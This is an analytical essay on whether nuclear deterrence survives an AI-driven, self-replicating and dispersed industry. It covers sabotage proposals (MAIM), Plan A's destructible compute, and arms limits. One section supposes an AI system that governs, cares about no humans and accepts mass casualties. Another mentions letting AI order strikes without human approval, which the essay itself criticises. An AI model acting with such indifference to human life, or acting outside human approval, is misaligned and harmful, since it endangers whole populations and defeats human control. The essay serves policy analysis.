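People disagree about whether a government should fear any retaliation, however small. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think the balance of forces matters little once some weapons are sure to get through, because a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would still devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Rodriguez found this view fairly convincing and compared an attack with 300 weapons to one with five.

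On this second view, shelters and dispersal could matter, because a government that expected to lose 2% of its people instead of 25% might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. But Winter-Levy notes that a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, more than the 124 that threatened a quarter of Americans in the estimate by McKinzie and colleagues. The comparison is only rough, since many submarine warheads are smaller than those assumed in the estimate. Even so, a government can't count on the smaller loss unless it is confident of finding nearly every submarine.

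Winter-Levy argues that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question rather than a technical one, and depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology. This concedes a good deal to the other side, because it means the argument that leaders would not gamble applies only to particular leaders.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

An elected government might also become less accountable to its citizens. Binder notes that states have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and argues that this need has helped make rulers accountable. People who supply neither money nor military service lose some of their influence over the government. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

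*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a military version of the same argument. Once machines run the economy and fight the wars, and a government's leaders are safe, the government has a perverse incentive to stop caring about its civilians, because the less it cares about them, the less a rival can threaten it with.

Neither writer claims that this must happen. Binder expects that within a decade or so of full automation, the same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, and he thinks the obstacles are political. Oil states also differ. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it remained one as it grew rich. That suggests that a country with firm institutions could keep them through automation, but Norway's example is less encouraging for countries whose institutions are weak when automation comes.

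If one state pulled far ahead within a few years, people who grew up under the old arrangement would still be running it. Its constitution, its army's habits and its politicians' feelings for their home towns wouldn't disappear just because its economy had doubled twice.

### A ruler in a bunker

The Soviet shelter programme shows that a government may protect its leaders before the rest of its people. It was meant to protect the leadership first, essential workers next and everyone else last, according to the CIA study summarised in *The Effects of Nuclear War*. By 1978 there were probably enough blast shelters for nearly all of about 110,000 leaders, but for only 10 to 20% of the people in cities. Another CIA report, *Soviet Civil Defense*, says that over 15 years the Soviet Union had made its greatest progress in protecting leaders and essential workers.

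Full automation would leave no essential workers. In the Soviet Union, steelworkers had a claim to shelter that pensioners lacked, because the state needed steel. In a robot economy they would lose that priority, and how well the government protected either group would depend on whether it cared about them or feared them.

A ruler with a bunker still has reasons to care about what happens above ground. The officers and officials who carry out his orders have families in the cities, and they might refuse orders that put those families at risk. He may not want to be remembered as the man who lost his country. He may also fear that a war will end his rule even if he survives it. Robots could replace many of the soldiers and police whose loyalty he needs, but then he would depend on whoever controls the robots.

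So the 48% in the table is closer to a worst case than to a description of dictators in general. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also doesn't expect such rulers to rush into a nuclear war they think they can "win". Its greater concern is that they will take risks short of war, such as seizing resources or negotiating by threats, and it gives the example of an accidental war over who gets more of the Moon's surface.

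That worry fits the standard theory of nuclear bargaining. Winter-Levy describes a contest between nuclear states as a "balance of nerves", in which the side more willing to risk escalation tends to win. A ruler who has little to lose would then gain leverage from automation without firing a weapon. He could occupy a disputed island and leave an elected government that fears for its cities to decide whether to escalate. That government might look for something else he would hate to lose.

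### An AI system with no population

No AI system governs a state, so this case is the most speculative. An AI that answered to nobody and cared about no humans would have no cities to lose. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's arguments about public opinion and the taboo on nuclear use wouldn't apply to it, except where it still needed human help. Their argument from uncertainty would apply only weakly. Like a president, the AI couldn't rehearse its attack, but it wouldn't need to if it were willing to accept a 91% chance of retaliation.

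Whether the threat of killing people would deter an AI depends on what the AI values. Its developers might have trained it to care about people, in which case the threat would deter it much as it deters a government. But it might also be indifferent to them, and then the threat would not deter it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies the same distinction to states, and predicts that an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms than a democracy about sacrifices for long-term security. A ruler who thought only of his country's position in 200 years might reason the same way as an AI that did not care about people.

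Retaliation could still deter such agents. The table leaves out other countries, which an agent that cares mainly about the distant future has particular reason to fear. An undamaged competitor could keep the lead that a strike gave it, and may own most of the resources the agent wanted by the time growth slows. With such a competitor, even an AI that could otherwise be content with a surviving 1% might fear for its factories more than an elected government would.

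## How a rival could restore its threat

A nuclear-armed rival would have years to watch the leading state's factories spread and could respond long before any war. It could give its existing forces new orders, build more weapons, automate its own industry, attack early or negotiate.

### New orders for existing weapons

The rival's fastest response is to aim its existing missiles at people, because retargeting a missile takes far less time than building one. Dispersing the factories does not protect the population.

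A state that can threaten only cities has few credible threats to make in a small dispute. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of an AI-rich United States that presses for Taiwan's independence. The United States gradually builds overwhelming conventional forces and uses propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over the island would be unwinnable and humiliating. No single step clearly justifies destroying an American city. Targeting people therefore protects the rival's survival better than its other interests. It would also make any nuclear war deadlier.

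The rival could also hold weapons back to interrupt regrowth. But if the sites outnumber the warheads, firing everything at once does more damage, because a site destroyed early can't copy itself. Suppose 1,000 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, face 2,000 equal sites that double every 1.2 years. If the rival fires all the warheads at once, 1,200 sites survive and grow to about 2,140 after a year. If it fires 500 at once and the other 500 after a year, about 2,450 sites remain after the second attack.

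Holding warheads in reserve is more useful once the rival has aimed one at every site it can find. A second warhead fired at the same site before the rival checks the damage has only a 16% chance of destroying something that still works, while one held until after the check has an 80% chance. A reserve also helps when the whole industry depends on a few plants. If there are five chip plants and the rival uses 15 warheads to destroy them, another 90 would let it repeat the attack six times as the plants reopen.

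The rival could immediately plan to hold weapons in reserve, but those weapons, its commanders and its means of finding targets would have to survive months or years of war. A submarine can stay hidden for months, but its crew eventually needs food and a port. A reserve has mixed effects on stability. It gives the leading state a reason to stop fighting, because that state still has something to lose, but also a reason to keep hunting the rival's submarines until it has sunk them all.

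### The race between sites and warheads

If the number of sites doubles every T and the arsenal stays the same size, the number of warheads per site halves every T. If the arsenal also grows, doubling every A years, the number of warheads per site halves every

T × A / (A − T) years

When A is twice T, this comes to 2T, so the rival's number of warheads per site falls half as fast. When A equals T, the ratio stays constant. The table starts with 1,000 equal sites and 1,000 warheads, and T is 1.2 years.

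| Years from start | Sites | Share destroyed, fixed arsenal | Share destroyed, arsenal doubles every 2.4 years | Share destroyed, arsenal doubles every 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2.4 | 4,000 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 4.8 | 16,000 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 7.2 | 64,000 | about 1% | 10% | 80% |

Premise 2 therefore holds only if the leading state adds sites faster than the rival adds warheads, and keeps doing so for years. A large arsenal at the start gives the rival only a temporary advantage. If it never built another warhead, starting with ten times as many would delay its loss of coverage by about four years.

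A rival would find it very hard to add warheads as fast as the leading state adds sites. In the last row it needs 64,000 warheads, more than the two superpowers combined had in 1987. It would need far more fissile material, missiles and launchers, and few states could expand production of all three within a year or two. The rival could keep up with far fewer warheads if the leading state enlarged existing plants instead of splitting its growing capacity among new sites.

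A rival has more time to respond to slower projects. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building its Golden Dome missile defence is three years, which is long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

A larger arsenal also reduces stability, because a rival with enough warheads to target thousands of factories could also target the leading state's missile silos. The leading state might see the buildup as preparation for a first strike, even if the rival sees it as a way to preserve its second strike. A desperate rival might also threaten to use weapons whose effects it could not confine to the enemy. That might restore fear of retaliation, but an accident would then endanger every country, including the rival.

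### A rival with its own replicating industry

The surest way for a rival to keep up is to grow equally fast. In Binder's example, the leading state has a two-year head start, so if both industries double every year, it stays four times as large as the rival. Because this ratio is constant, the rival can compensate by devoting a larger share of its output to weapons.

At the invented country's prices, a warhead costs $100 million, so one for each of the country's 10,000 sites would cost $1 trillion. If the rival's industry is worth $5 trillion, a quarter of the country's $20 trillion, the warheads would cost a fifth of its value. When the country doubles its sites, the rival needs another $1 trillion of warheads, a fifth of what the rival builds in the same year.

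However, the rival can't use the output it spends on warheads to expand its industry. If it spends a fifth of its new output on warheads while the leading state reinvests everything, the rival's industry doubles every 15 months instead of every 12. After five years it has enough warheads for only about 60% of the leading state's sites, and after ten years for about 30%. The rival falls behind more slowly if the leading state also diverts output to consumption, interceptors or the extra work of dispersal.

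This response requires advanced AI, chips and robots, and it takes years. Its effect on stability depends on how evenly matched the two states are. Two industries of similar size would restore mutual vulnerability, but each government would worry that a short delay could leave it permanently behind.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent but that other countries will probably outgrow Russia, largely because China has a substantial AI industry and Russia does not. China has about 600 warheads, and its mix of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles is less developed than Russia's. But it could automate its own factories, use AI advisers to resist AI propaganda, and develop new weapons. An American government would then be too uncertain to risk a first strike. The delay would give China time to strengthen its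 forces, which would prolong the uncertainty.

Russia has many more warheads, but its position weakens over time unless a country such as China supplies it with chips and advanced models. According to the post, smaller nuclear powers would probably be even easier to overpower, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other states. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

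These verdicts are one writer's quick judgements, mostly about finding or intercepting weapons. But they fit the race between sites and warheads well, because it too favours a growing industry over a large but fixed arsenal. The verdict on China depends on how much computing China can obtain. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models attacks on AI infrastructure, puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 14% and assumes that tighter chip controls will reduce it to 9%.

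A country strong in manufacturing might still overtake one that is strong in AI. In the fictional scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States and China sabotage each other for about a year, then fight a war with drones and robots. China wins because its industry grows faster, and China undermines nuclear deterrence before the war turns nuclear. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but the United States could be the rival that needs to restore its threat.

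### The years before dispersal is complete

With a fixed arsenal, the rival can destroy most of the industry at the start of the race but only a fifth of it two doublings later. A rival government that expects this has a reason to act while its threat still works. Two doublings take 2.4 years if the doubling time T is 1.2 years, and two months if T is one month.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with an imagined Cold War in which the United States acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union diversified its forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, new weapons appeared slowly enough for each side to adapt.

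*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* (MAIM is a sabotage proposal) argues that the AI race strengthens the incentive for a first strike on a competitor's AI infrastructure. But an attack on the leading state's factories could start a nuclear war in which the rival would lose its own cities. The attack makes sense only if the rival's leaders think waiting would be even worse, and they would have to judge that from forecasts of an industry nobody has built before.

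The leading state's precautions could add to the danger. If it disperses quickly and secretly to shorten its vulnerable period, the rival has to decide what to do with less time and less information. Dispersing slowly and openly would ease that pressure but leave the leading state vulnerable for longer. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to complete its first doubling, so there would probably be time to negotiate, but a government might not recognise the importance of those years until they were nearly over.

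### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to act early without starting a nuclear war, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres.

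*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the argument that rivals will sabotage AI infrastructure. On this argument, a large enough lead in AI would bring military dominance, so other states couldn't ignore it. The infrastructure is also expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which makes it easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat of sabotage clear and reliable, so that states develop AI more slowly and on terms they can all accept.

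To keep the threat from escalating, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends clearly communicated steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and AI infrastructure far from population centres. A strike on a remote data centre would kill few people, so a rival could threaten one more credibly than it could threaten a city. A huge data centre in a desert is also easy to destroy. If the leading state instead spread the same computing over thousands of small sites, the rival would need thousands of strikes, and a robotic industry could replace the losses quickly.

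Most critics doubt that a state would dare to carry out the threat, because the victim might retaliate massively and no obvious event would justify the attack. The main practical objection is that even a successful attack might only delay the victim. The model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* takes a forecast of each country's computing power, subtracts what an attack would destroy, and calculates how much later the country would reach superintelligence.

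Destroying 90% of a country's computing causes little delay in the model, because the country makes more new chips each year than the year before. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but leaves the chip factories intact. After one year the country has 55% of the chips it would otherwise have had, after two years 78%, and after three 89%.

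Attacking the chip factories instead makes the longest delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early, and by the time there is much evidence of dangerous AI, the country already has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both keeps the threat useful for longer. In the heaviest and most effective version, the attacker also destroys 90% of new computing every month after the initial strike, which amounts to a continuing war.

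The model's overall estimate is that an attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is never more than three years. The victim can nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories by giving nine-tenths of its surviving computing power to its leading AI company for research. Even a limited campaign would have several dozen targets, and according to the post, a Chinese attack on American computing is almost infeasible.

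In the model, AI speeds up its own development and the victim keeps building at any cost. According to the post, though, investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for data centres that an enemy might bomb. A government could pay instead, but perhaps not immediately. Present-day chip factories would take years to replace, but a self-replicating industry might rebuild them in months.

A delay of a few years could still matter, because a rival two years behind would catch up if sabotage stopped the leader for three. But the leader would probably strike back, and in the model's China example, this retaliation leaves China further behind than before.

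### Computing that each side could destroy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in 2026 that states deliberately keep their computing easy to destroy. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains that the plan's main principles are slower development, public research, broad access to AI, and reversible progress.

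Reversibility is needed because computing power keeps growing during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, both states could race towards superintelligence with ten or a hundred times the computing power they had when they signed. Kokotajlo therefore wants a collapse to trigger the destruction of the data centres built since the agreement.

Under an arrangement its designers call mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its in Canada, within America's. Each side could then destroy the other's machines without attacking its homeland or, ideally, killing anyone. The chips could also have kill switches that the rival controls. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes one version, in which chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the other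 state. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the whole arrangement a version of MAIM.

Each state would also need to know how the other was using its chips. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, auditors in chip factories and data centres would let each government confirm that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could inspect.

This reverses the strategy of dispersal, since the leading state would deliberately leave its most valuable machines exposed. But exposing a robotic industry's data centres would not be enough because, as Forethought points out, surviving chip factories could quickly replace them, and surviving robots could quickly replace the factories. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the other side can easily destroy. Enforcing the agreement could then mean destroying most of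 both countries' physical economies.

The threat is hard to believe because, if the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would then lose its own. Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation, but here that fear would discourage China from punishing the violation.

China might also end up weaker relative to the United States. Each country would keep some older computing hardware in storage, beyond its rival's reach. By Forethought's reading of the plan, China would have roughly half as much computing as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed the exposed data centres.

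The strikes might also come too late. After years of accumulating chips, a cheating state might complete an uncontrolled surge in AI development within days, or copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were hit. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anybody checked it.

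Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something similar, at 5–20%. Forethought tentatively prefers to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve through better software. Less hardware would mean a slower race if the agreement failed, and no government would have to destroy an economy to enforce it. But improved software is harder to contain than chips, and safety researchers might find the resulting AI systems harder to understand.

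### Bargaining for limits

A rival could also ask the leading state to limit its growth. Under Plan A, countries would cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes how governments would auction permits for new computing and robots.

A common cap on growth rates would remove the lasting difference in growth on which the regrowth argument depends, provided the rival's industry could keep pace. It would do little for a rival whose arsenal stayed the same size, because if the number of sites doubled every year, the number of warheads per site would still halve every year. That rival would need a limit on the number of independent sites, or a promise to leave some essential plants exposed to attack.

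In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable, accepting strict limits on missile defences so that each could still retaliate. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Similar limits on robotic industry would be harder to verify. Interceptor sites were few and had one purpose, but inspectors would struggle to tell a factory that makes the leading state harder to deter from one that makes household appliances.

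NIPP (2026) similarly objects to treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI has many uses and countries compete over the computing, chip factories and skilled people behind it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses part of this problem by proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing used to train AI, track chips and verify how their owners use them. The proposal describes this as technically sufficient if governments act now, but less effective as AI methods improve. Chips are easier to count than factories, and may also be the hardest input for a dispersed industry to replace.

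Even perfect inspections wouldn't make the terms acceptable. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer less capable AI under their own control. The leading state might also refuse, since it would give up an advantage that grows every year. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend more modest talks about shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with no negotiated limits. Such talks could start soon and would threaten neither side, but they wouldn't slow the spread of factories.

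A rival's bargaining power also declines as the industry disperses. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure of its own might threaten American and Chinese AI projects to force a negotiation while it still could. Russia fits that description better than China does. Its threat would be strongest while the essential machines were at a few dozen sites, so it would have a reason to make it before knowing how powerful the new industry would become.
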